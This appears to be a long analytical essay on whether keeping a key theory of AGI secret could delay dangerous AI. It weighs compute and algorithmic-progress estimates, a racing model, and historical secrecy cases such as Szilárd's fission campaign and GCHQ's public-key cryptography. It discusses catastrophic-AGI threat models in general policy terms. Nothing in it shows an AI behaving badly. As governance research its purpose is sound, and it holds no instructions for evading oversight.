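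The brain is good evidence that a compact design exists, but weaker evidence that such a design is easy to find, since evolution took a very long time to find the brain's. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* did not accept that a simple core means the finished algorithms come quickly. Byrnes agrees that the discovery is difficult. When people object that someone would already have found such a design, he points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize but may have an elegant proof. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake.

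The figure of one graphics card is the least certain part because it rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he chooses not to defend in this essay. If the figure is too low by a factor of a thousand, an AGI would need a thousand cards, which would exclude hobbyists but not a well-funded startup.

Hanson argued the opposite when he debated Yudkowsky in 2008. He thought that capable minds depend on many separate pieces of knowledge and technique, most of them small, and that no team in a basement could produce enough of them to overtake everyone else. On his view, an enabling theory would be spread across an industry rather than contained in one document.

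The record of the past decade looks more like Hanson's picture. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together these multiply to about 11 a year, and hardware and money account for a little over half of that growth (counted in doublings). They attribute the algorithmic part largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

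Someone who knew every algorithm would still need a very large machine. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of Llama 3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, took 30.84 million processor-hours. On eight of the same processors, it would have taken about 440 years. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, trained its V3 model in 2.788 million hours on slightly weaker processors, which would take about 40 years on eight of them. The largest AI companies have since moved on to data centres that draw gigawatts of power.

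Results from 2026 also suggest that the expensive route goes further than Byrnes expected. He predicted that language models would remain a mundane research aid, like code editors and search engines. Genewein and colleagues list cases that are hard to describe that way, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check, and nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system that an AI found on its own and drafted repairs for.

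Even if an expensive route works, a cheap one may also exist. The same authors report a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe is not enough for human-level AGI, and that researchers are still looking for missing ingredients such as continual learning. They expect most of these to be extensions of present methods. They also think a paradigm shift is possible and might greatly reduce the data or energy needed, but they consider it nearly impossible to forecast. So premise 2 is about a development that nobody can rule out or date.

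### How fast the cost is falling

Even without a breakthrough, an AI of any given ability gets cheaper to build every year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same level of capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

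Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post that Byrnes revised in February 2026, begins with three that roughly agree. Epoch found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4, and a group of academics estimated 3. A newer Epoch estimate, which Genewein and colleagues cite, is about 6. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives a much higher factor of between 16 and 60, based on models from 2023 to 2025 and including the training that follows the main run.

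A small group that needs a ten-thousandfold saving to repeat what a large one has done would have to wait almost nine years at Epoch's older rate, about five at its newer one, and between two and a little over three at MIRI's rates.

The estimates partly measure different things. MIRI asked how much less compute later developers needed to match a capability that someone had already reached. In a LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter objected that the high figure came largely from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily be more efficient. The commenter expected that excluding those models would bring the result back towards the older estimates, which track the most efficient methods available at each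 date.

That objection to 60 as a measure of scientific progress is fair, but the withholding argument is about followers, who gain as much from avoiding a leader's waste as from a new idea. I would therefore give the catch-up figure more weight here, though I doubt its upper end will hold if the leader was efficient to begin with.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload will fall by at least a factor of four a year, even if investment in hardware stops growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If the trend holds, many groups will eventually be able to afford whatever the largest companies can do now, and withholding a single insight would not prevent it. The largest companies would get there years earlier, though, so the small groups would not be the first to take the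 risk.

### From an insight to a budget

A sudden insight would change the order in which people reach AGI. A training run of 10^26 operations needs a major company's data centre. If somebody found a way to get the same result with a ten-thousandth of the computation, the run would take only 10^22 operations. Eight processors that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second could finish it in about 36 days. Before the insight, they would have needed about 990 years.

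At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the original run costs about $208 million and the new one about $21,000. A few dozen organisations might spend $208 million on one experiment, but a graduate student with a grant could spend $21,000. If the insight cut the computation needed by a factor of only 100, the run would cost about $2.1 million, which many startups and most governments could afford. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed attempts, which could easily cost more than the final run. They also assume that the 10^26-operation run produces an AGI, and nobody knows whether it would.

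A less obvious assumption is that the insight helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this against past algorithmic progress. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed the important innovations of that period from small models, one at a time, and measured how much efficiency fell. Together, these innovations explained less than a factor of 10. Further innovations from the literature added less than another factor of 10, which left at least a factor of 220 unexplained.

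*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains that most of the missing part comes from innovations that save more compute in larger training runs. A small group that adopted them would get only a fraction of the advertised saving. Epoch AI similarly found that DeepSeek's most effective innovations were also ones that work best at scale.

This suggests that a few innovations mattered much more than a long list of small ones, contrary to Hanson, and that those few were of little use to anyone without a large computer, contrary to Byrnes. In an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, had said of the earlier, more optimistic estimate that such gains make new levels of AI performance "accessible to more users" each year. The later finding suggests that this is less true for users with small budgets.

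Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern as moderate evidence that trying to limit algorithmic progress without also limiting compute will not work. So for the language models of the past decade, controlling hardware has been more promising than controlling ideas. Byrnes replies that the pattern comes from how language models depend on data and compute, and would not carry over to a brain-like method, though nobody can check this until such a method exists.

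### One careless builder among many

If one early failure is fatal, as *AGI Ruin* claims, a great deal depends on the number of groups. Suppose that n of them have the theory, and that each of them independently builds an unsafe AGI too early with probability p. The chance that none of them does is (1−p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1−p)^n

If p is 1%, the probability is 3% for three groups, 26% for 30 and 95% for 300. It passes 50% at 69 groups. For the tens of thousands of actors Byrnes describes, it is practically 100%.

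By the same formula, ordinary caution helps little once many groups are involved. To keep the total chance below 10% with 300 groups, each would have to keep its own risk below about one in 2,850. With 10,000 groups, the limit is about one in 95,000. Hardly any organisation could show that it meets such a standard, and nobody could check 10,000 of them. More years raise the total risk just as more groups do. If p is the chance per year, three groups working for ten years run the same total risk as 30 groups working for one.

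Real groups are not independent, because they read the same papers and hire from the same universities. If one of them overlooks a danger, the others probably will too. In the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, the chance of disaster stays at 1% however many there are. More realistically, suppose nobody knows how tempting it will be to build early, and p, each group's chance of building too early, is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% for all of them. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 300 groups builds too early drops from 95% to about 63%. Shared habits therefore weaken the argument, but most of its force remains.

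Other corrections go the opposite way. A fixed p assumes that the three-hundredth group is as careful as the third, but the groups that can join only after the cost has fallen sharply probably include many with no safety staff and no oversight. On the other hand, most people who could afford a $21,000 experiment have no interest in this one. Some newcomers would also use the theory to work on a safe design, which the formula leaves out.

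### Easy nukes and recipes for ruin

Bostrom makes the same point with an invented history in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Real atomic bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to make that only governments have managed it. He asks what would have happened if physics had turned out differently and anyone could make "easy nukes" with a piece of metal, some glass and a source of electricity. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, a large population always contains a few people who do, and civilisation as we know it would probably not have survived the discovery. Nobody could have known in advance that the bomb would be difficult to make.

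In this comparison, computing power takes the place of uranium. If AGI needs a data centre that uses as much electricity as a power station supplies, governments can find the builders and supervise them, as they do with enrichment plants. If Byrnes is right that a graphics card is enough, AGI is an easy nuke. Millions of homes already have the materials and only the theory is missing, so withholding it would matter most in this case.

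In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen generalises the idea to "recipes for ruin": simple, inexpensive procedures that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow, and that would do catastrophic damage to humanity. None is known today. Nielsen thinks someone will probably discover one if science continues under its present institutions, but admits that this is an opinion he doesn't argue for in detail.

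He does offer a reason to distrust our sense of what is plausible. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert pieces of metal, each of which one person could carry safely. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, predicted that it would never go off. Without relativity and particle physics, there was no reason to think otherwise. By the same reasoning, a cheap AGI sounding absurd today is weak evidence that nobody can build one. It is not evidence that somebody can, since far more absurd-sounding devices have failed than worked.

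Nielsen adds that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on the world it appears in. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that has immunity, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if a working shield came first. An enabling theory would be less dangerous in a world that already had a tested safe design. Some recipes may never have a good enough defence, and he calls these "dominant". If AGI were one of them, waiting for a safe design would not help, because a careless builder could still do the damage after careful ones had succeeded.

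Nielsen also worries about deliberate misuse. A perfectly obedient AGI would still give enormous power to whoever used it, and he mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to obtain weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. Such a group would cause harm on purpose, so its p in the formula above is close to 1, and one such group makes catastrophe likely no matter how many others are conscientious.

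### What a shared theory does to a race

So far p has been a fixed number, but a group that fears being overtaken may take fewer precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins the race. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e (enmity) measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

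If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the best choice for each of n teams is

s = μ / (n × e)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Each part makes sense on its own. More rivals leave each team with less chance of winning, so it gives up less by taking a bigger risk, and more enmity makes losing worse. A wide range of skill makes the teams safer, because the race then depends mostly on ability and cutting corners gains little. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

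Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely in the model when every team can see how skilled the others are. The leader then knows exactly how much safety it can choose before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to overtake, and it sets its safety level at that limit, which is its lead divided by e. In the same two-team case the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. Teams take less care in close races when they know each other's skill, and most races are fairly close when skill is drawn at random.

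The information in this result is about who is ahead, not the technical knowledge that a published theory would spread, so the result alone doesn't justify keeping the theory secret. In the model, publication would raise n, because more teams could enter, and lower μ, the range of skill, because all teams would start from the same theory. If n goes from two to five and μ falls from 1 to one half, the first formula gives a safety level of one tenth and a 90% chance of disaster.

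These percentages depend on the model's assumptions that safety always slows a team down, that the first AGI decides everything, and that teams cannot make agreements or learn from a rival's accident. In one case, the model also favours openness about who is ahead. A leader whose lead is at least e can take full safety precautions without needing to hurry, and it knows this when everyone can see the lead. A group that alone had an enabling theory might therefore do better to keep the theory secret but let its rivals see how far behind they were, provided that announcing its lead did not prompt them to look for the theory.

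## How long withholding could delay a dangerous result

Withholding an enabling theory helps only until someone else has the theory too. Premise 3 is that this takes a useful amount of time, and a delay is useful if someone can finish a safe design before it ends. A ten-year delay is very useful if safe AGI needs eight years of work, and much less useful if it needs forty.

### A race between three events

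An illustrative model with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that researchers finish a safe design at a rate of s a year, which for small values is roughly the chance that they finish in any given year. Outsiders rediscover the withheld theory at a rate of r, and insiders leak it at a rate of k. If rediscovery or a leak counts as failure, the chance that safety comes first is

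s / (s + r + k)

With s at 0.05, r at 0.10 and k at 0.05, the chance that safety comes first is 25%. A secret with those values of r and k lasts 1/(r + k) years on average, or 6.7 years. If the group publishes instead, and the rate at which somebody builds a dangerous AGI is then 1 a year, the chance that safety comes first is 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. Withholding therefore makes a good outcome about five times as likely in this example, though still unlikely.

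Secrecy also slows safety work, because fewer people can read the theory. In the example, secrecy would have to cut s by 85%, from 0.05 to 0.0075, before withholding did no better than publishing. So withholding can still be better even if it slows safety research considerably, provided that publication would lead someone to build the AGI within about a year. If builders would need ten years even with the theory, publishing gives a 33% chance and does better than withholding.

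The 25% estimate is too pessimistic because it counts every rediscovery as a failure. Someone would still have to build the machine, and if that takes a year on average, the chance that safety comes first rises to 29%. The second discoverer might also keep quiet. If half of them do, the effective rediscovery rate r is 0.05, and the original formula gives 33%.

A much more important assumption is that the rates are constant, so that a safe design is as likely to arrive next year as in the twentieth year. Research with many stages doesn't work like that. If a safe design takes exactly 20 years, which is also the average wait when s is 0.05, the theory has to stay secret for all 20, and the chance of that is 5%. Withholding is still better than publication, which leaves practically no chance of a safe design arriving in time, but neither policy is reliable.

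Nobody has a good way to estimate s. Withholding succeeds 57% of the time if s is 0.2 a year, and 6% if it is 0.01. But there is some historical evidence about r and k.

### Szilárd's campaign for silence

The best-documented attempt by scientists to suppress a dangerous result began with Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England. In 1933 he realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would multiply. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes this as an attempt to control how people used the idea. Szilárd failed to get officials interested in it, though another historian, Alex Wellerstein, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that he thinks this was Szilárd's main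 aim.

In 1935 Szilárd proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other instead of publishing them openly. Nobody had observed the chain reaction that prompted his proposal, and leading British physicists thought it unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms he had in mind.

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium atom by a neutron. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), only Szilárd and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction before then. Once news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility independently within about a week. For this idea, r had been roughly one rediscovery in five years, and it rose several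 hundredfold because someone working on a different problem had supplied the missing piece. Anyone who withholds a theory of AGI faces the same difficulty, because a decade without a rediscovery is little evidence of how likely one is in the year after a related discovery.

Szilárd, in New York, asked Fermi to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilárd recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst. On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable proposing restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He did not mention secrecy, and he remarked that every nuclear physics laboratory was presumably studying fission.

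No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilárd's group at Columbia University had just found the same thing. A chain reaction needs an average of more than one neutron per fission, with some to spare for losses, and the Columbia physicists estimated about two. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Szilárd and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to withhold the papers. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

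When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilárd replied that the number of neutrons was still unpublished. He also expected Joliot to eventually agree to withhold results if Columbia did not publish, because Columbia could read Joliot's results but Joliot could not read Columbia's.

Szilárd and the physicist Victor Weisskopf then worked out a practical scheme and cabled it to Paris on 31 March. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that the scheme would work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate. A rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and the editor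 of the *Physical Review* helped to recruit others, but the scheme still needed the French to agree.

Joliot's team called the proposal very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons. Szilárd cabled that those neutrons, which come out some seconds after fission, were a harmless side effect. Joliot answered that his opinion was "to publish now". *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American account of 1945, blames his refusal on a single letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined.

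By Weart's account, the French had other reasons. They expected nuclear power long before nuclear bombs, and they needed to be first in order to raise money for it. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team also doubted that everybody would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They thought manuscripts circulating in four countries would reach Germany anyway. In the model's terms, they thought r and k were both so high that silence would hurt them badly and achieve nothing.

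They were wrong about r, at least for the moment. They believed that scientists everywhere were working hard on the question, but only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment, and it was willing to wait. Researchers racing to make a discovery may easily overestimate how many rivals they have.

On 22 April 1939, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the Ministry of Education and two others to the War Office. Germany held a secret meeting on fission a week after publication and then started a secret project. The Columbia group had kept its papers out of print for only a few weeks.

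The scheme needed every group to agree, which is hard to achieve even when most people are willing. If each of five groups independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, there is only a 33% chance that all five will.

### The withheld measurement

After war broke out, Szilárd had more success. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper concluding that a nuclear reactor could probably work, and asked the editor not to print it. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Their result suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as the moderator a reactor needs to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him to keep this secret, but George Pegram, the senior physicist the Columbia group took such disputes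 to, eventually asked Fermi not to publish the figure.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd a paper on how a reactor might turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilárd persuaded him to delay publication as well. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they had not seen any connection with fission. Voluntary silence only works if researchers recognise which results they should withhold. Around the beginning of June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had started to organise a committee to screen fission papers before publication. Protests over the Berkeley paper helped his case, and within a few weeks physicists in America had censored the whole field there without government help.

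German scientists concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they relied on heavy water, which was so scarce that they never got enough. In 1976 Weart thought that publishing the American figure for carbon's absorption could conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is probably the most impressive success claimed for scientific self-censorship.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reconstruct the German decision from wartime reports and modern simulations. They give absorption in millibarns, a unit for how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, had predicted 3.0 for pure carbon in an early report to the German army. Anderson and Fermi measured 3.0 in April 1940, almost certainly because of experimental errors, and a later American measurement gave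 4.9. Fermi therefore withheld a figure that Heisenberg had already predicted.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested the best graphite German industry could supply in quantity and measured its neutron absorption at 9.2. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe subtracted what he thought the impurities had absorbed, got 7.5 for the carbon itself, give or take 1, and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The traditional story is that he had overlooked boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Fermi made nearly the same test in the same month and ran into the same puzzle, because burning the graphite to examine its ash let much of the boron escape.

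Bothe's sample really was bad. With modern values, its absorption is about 7.7, almost exactly at the limit, compared with 4.1 for the graphite in the first American reactor. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within a few months. When the army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that Bothe's carbon contained boron but rejected graphite anyway, because it believed that nobody could make purer graphite. The purest graphite was made from petroleum coke, which the graphite makers had got from America until the supply stopped in January 1940. Coke of every kind was scarce, and the steel mills needed it. The Americans succeeded because an oil company in Pennsylvania happened to produce coke with very little boron.

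Park and colleagues make a strong case that graphite was impractical for Germany by 1942. Their case is a little weaker for 1940, when a published American result might have prompted an earlier search for purer carbon. Secrecy probably had little effect, though, because the Germans lacked more than that result. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a longer study by Katja Grace, similarly concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein gives more weight to the screening system that Szilárd's campaign left behind, which gradually became part of the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

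Withholding a theory of AGI achieves most against a rival that has everything else it needs. It achieves less if the rival also lacks computing power, just as withholding a graphite measurement achieves less against a country without good coke to make graphite from.

### An idea found twice

In the 1970s the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret while outsiders independently discovered it. This method lets two people who have never exchanged a secret send each other private messages over a line that anyone can tap. The recipient gives everybody a key for locking messages and keeps secret the key that unlocks them.

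James Ellis of GCHQ was the first to think of public-key encryption. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that everyone considered secure communication impossible without a shared secret, so there was "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible". He changed his mind when he came across a wartime report from an American telephone company about a way to protect speech. The recipient adds noise to the line so that an eavesdropper can't make out the speech, then subtracts the noise. This method was impractical, but it showed that no shared secret was necessary if the recipient took part in the scrambling. One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether ordinary written messages could be protected the same way, and within a few minutes he proved that they could in principle. His report is dated January 1970.

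GCHQ needed almost four more years to find a practical method, which Clifford Cocks described in November 1973. The method is short enough to fit on a postcard. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and gives out only their product, N. The sender raises the message M to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. For example, if the primes are 5 and 7, N is 35. The message 3 becomes 12, because 3^35 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 35. A recipient who knows the primes can work out that the original message leaves the same remainder as 12^5 when divided by 7, and the same remainder as 12^3 when divided by 5. Both remainders are 3, and 3 is the only number below 35 that fits. An eavesdropper would first have to split N into its primes, which is easy for 35 but extremely hard for a number hundreds of digits long.

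Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976. In April 1977, three researchers at MIT described RSA, a method that differs only superficially from Cocks's. According to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie*, Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, which GCHQ did not officially disclose until 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepts that GCHQ made the discovery in parallel.

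The basic idea therefore stayed out of public view for about six and a half years, and the practical method for about three and a half. Those intervals correspond to r values of about 0.16 and 0.29. The leak rate must have been very low, because a small group whose profession was secrecy kept its role largely hidden for decades. The public still got the method because outsiders discovered it independently.

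One interval is very weak evidence about a rate. If rediscovery happens at a constant rate, a wait of six and a half years is compatible with rates from about 0.4% to 57% a year (95% confidence interval). Famous cases are also a biased sample, because a withheld result that nobody rediscovers leaves no record for historians to write about. This probably makes r look higher than it is.

### Flaws in software

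In computer security, a zero-day flaw is a hole in a program that its maker does not know about. Attackers and intelligence agencies have good reason to keep such holes secret. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied more than 200 of these flaws, supplied by a vulnerability research group. According to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017), the flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. That means they lost their secrecy at a rate of about 0.145 a year, counting all causes, which is close to the 0.15 in the model.

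These data also give some support to the assumption of a constant rate. With a constant rate and an average life of 6.9 years, a quarter of the flaws would be gone within 2.0 years and a quarter would last beyond 9.6. The actual figures were 1.51 and 9.5 years, so the flaws disappeared slightly faster than predicted at first and almost exactly as predicted later.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, measured how often different people report the same flaw. This happened to 12.7% of all the flaws in their data, 10.8% of those in Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% of those in its Android system. These are shares of flaws, not yearly rates, so they can't go directly into the formula. They could also understate how often others would find a flaw that was kept secret, because once the maker repairs a flaw, nobody can find it in the current version.

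For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of vulnerability rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. If people searched independently, rediscoveries would be spread much more evenly over time. Probably a new tool or a change in the program leads several people to the same discovery at once, much as the discovery of fission led several physicists to the idea of a chain reaction. Anyone who has just found a powerful result should therefore ask what made it possible to find. If the answer is a paper that everyone in the field read last month, r is high now. If nobody else finds the result during that first wave, it becomes more likely to stay secret.

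A software flaw is an imperfect stand-in for a theory of AGI. The flaw already exists in a particular program, and people look for such flaws for a living, knowing there are more to find. A compact theory of intelligence may not exist, and few people search for one full-time. These differences suggest a lower r, but the far larger reward for finding such a theory could raise it.

### Ideas leak whole, and know-how leaks in pieces

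Anyone who understands Cocks's method can reveal all of it in a short conversation, whereas an engineer who defects from a weapons project can reveal only what one engineer knows. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime research, made a similar distinction in a September 1945 letter to President Truman, which Wellerstein quotes in his interview with Grace. Bush wrote that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in how it was constructed and in the manufacturing processes. He thought the United States could not keep the science behind it from Russia without also keeping it from most American scientists.

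Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory agreed. They tried to warn policymakers, according to CERN Courier, that the underlying ideas could not stay secret and that many nations could build bombs if they obtained the fissionable material. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, a group of physicists wrote in 1946 that any physicist anywhere could have worked out their book's contents from the government's official report and the open literature.

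The rest was know-how. To make graphite pure enough for the first reactor, the manufacturer raised its furnaces from 2,400°C to about 3,000°C, used special wrapping paper and had the workers' clothes washed in soap without boron. None of this is profound, but a rival would have had to work out hundreds of such details. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, half the time the Americans had predicted, according to Houghton's account of American intelligence on foreign bomb projects. Ord calls Soviet spying on the American and British projects a dramatic success. The idea of a chain reaction had reached three more people in a week, but the Soviet Union needed four years to match the American test, even with excellent physicists, a published official account and spies inside the project.

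This seems to contradict the 2013 commenter who thought that a group could hide a small trade secret but not a large body of knowledge that many people must develop. The commenter was right that a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 5% with five people and 63% with 100. But a leak from a large body of knowledge usually reveals only part of it, and the recipient still has to redo the rest. A short idea is easier to guard while few people know it, but a single leak can reveal all of it.

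In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky imagined what he would do about AGI if he ruled the world. He would start a research project on an island, with pay to match the top hedge funds, where people could work together without publishing. That would reduce the temptation to leave, but it would not affect what outsiders discovered. He called this an impossible thought experiment and said that no reasonable law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

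This puts premises 2 and 3 in tension. An enabling theory is most dangerous if it is short and easy to use, like the simple core of intelligence that Byrnes expects, but such a theory would also leak in full. If the theory were a long list of engineering details, a group could probably protect its lead for years, but the theory would also be less useful to a small group that obtained part of it.

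Short ideas can still be hard to find. The American bomb programme went two years without considering the type of uranium bomb that works, which uses fast neutrons, until British scientists explained it. The German programme apparently never considered it. During the war, the Americans, British and Soviets all tried to separate uranium with centrifuges and gave up. After the war, small teams got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes to existing techniques, and the machines were about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives. Ord attributes the wartime failures to teams committing too early to one basic design. Well-funded experts can therefore overlook an easier method for years. A withheld theory might stay hidden for that long too, but the fact that nobody has found such a theory yet is little reassurance that none exists.

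Knowing that a result exists makes it much easier to find, because it attracts people who would otherwise have worked on something else and keeps them from giving up after the first failures. Ellis and his colleagues were sure that public-key cryptography was impossible, so they did not look for it until a single impractical example changed their minds. After Diffie and Hellman proposed the idea in public, a practical method appeared within ten months. Inside GCHQ, where only a few people could work on it, the same step had taken almost four years.

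The fact that a withheld theory exists is therefore one of the most valuable parts of the secret. If an announcement raised r from 0.10 to 0.50 in the model, the average life of the secret would fall from 6.7 years to 1.8, and the chance that safety comes first would fall from 25% to 8%. Impressive demonstrations and sudden changes in a group's hiring could have the same effect without an announcement. Under the racing model, a group should in some cases let its rivals see its lead to calm a race, but doing so would also shorten the life of the secret and make it less likely that safety comes first.

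### Research by machines

All of these historical estimates come from a time when only people did research. The value of r depends on how many researchers are looking in roughly the right place and how likely each is to succeed in a year. AI systems that do research could raise both, and the people running them would not need to suspect that a secret existed. They could tell many copies to look for more efficient ways to learn.

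There are already signs of this where a computer can check the answer, as with the mathematical manuscripts and Linux flaws that Genewein and colleagues listed. Machines found those flaws, including any that someone was keeping secret, so RAND's 2017 figure of 6.9 years for a flaw's average life is probably too long for widely used software today.

These results don't show that an AI could rediscover a new theory of intelligence. Finding a flaw in a known program is a much narrower task, and a mathematician usually starts from a stated problem. AI developers also have an interest in making such results look impressive, so independent checks are better evidence than the number of manuscripts. But a theory of learning suits automated search in one respect, because a candidate can be a short program that a researcher tests by running it to see whether it learns faster than existing methods.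 If the advantage appears in small experiments, an AI could run thousands of them with little computing power. If it appears only at great scale, as with the major innovations in language models, the need for computing power would limit machines as much as people.

If automated research makes rediscovery ten times faster and changes nothing else, r rises to 1.0 in the model and the average secret lasts less than a year. The chance that safety comes first falls to 4.5%, slightly below the chance with publication, so withholding would be useless. If safety research also becomes ten times faster, the chance with withholding rises to 32%, even though the secret still lasts less than a year. Publication would do equally well in that case if builders still needed a year, for example because they had to wait for hardware. If building also becomes ten times faster, the chance with publication falls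 back to about 5%, and withholding is worthwhile again.

So how automated researchers affect premise 3 depends on what they speed up most, and there is some reason to expect that they will speed up rediscovery most. An AI looking for a better learning method gets a score after every experiment, but one looking for a safe design has no score as good, because a system that behaves well while weak may behave differently once powerful, and no one can safely test that in advance.

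## Telling hazardous theory from safety research

Safety researchers need theory, and some of it would help a careless builder as much as a careful one. Premise 4 is that researchers can separate hazardous theory from the work needed for safety. If they can't, a group that withholds everything dangerous will also withhold much of its safety research.

### Topics that only a careful builder needs

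Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov argued about this on LessWrong in 2011 and 2012. Dai worked on decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. This is harder for machines than for people, partly because a machine may have exact copies whose choices always match its own. A related topic, logical uncertainty, is uncertainty about facts that a machine could work out but hasn't yet, such as the trillionth digit of π. According to Dai's later account, the early Singularity Institute thought researchers had to solve decision theory before anyone built an AGI, because a machine with a flawed version might give in to certain threats or fail to cooperate with other machines.

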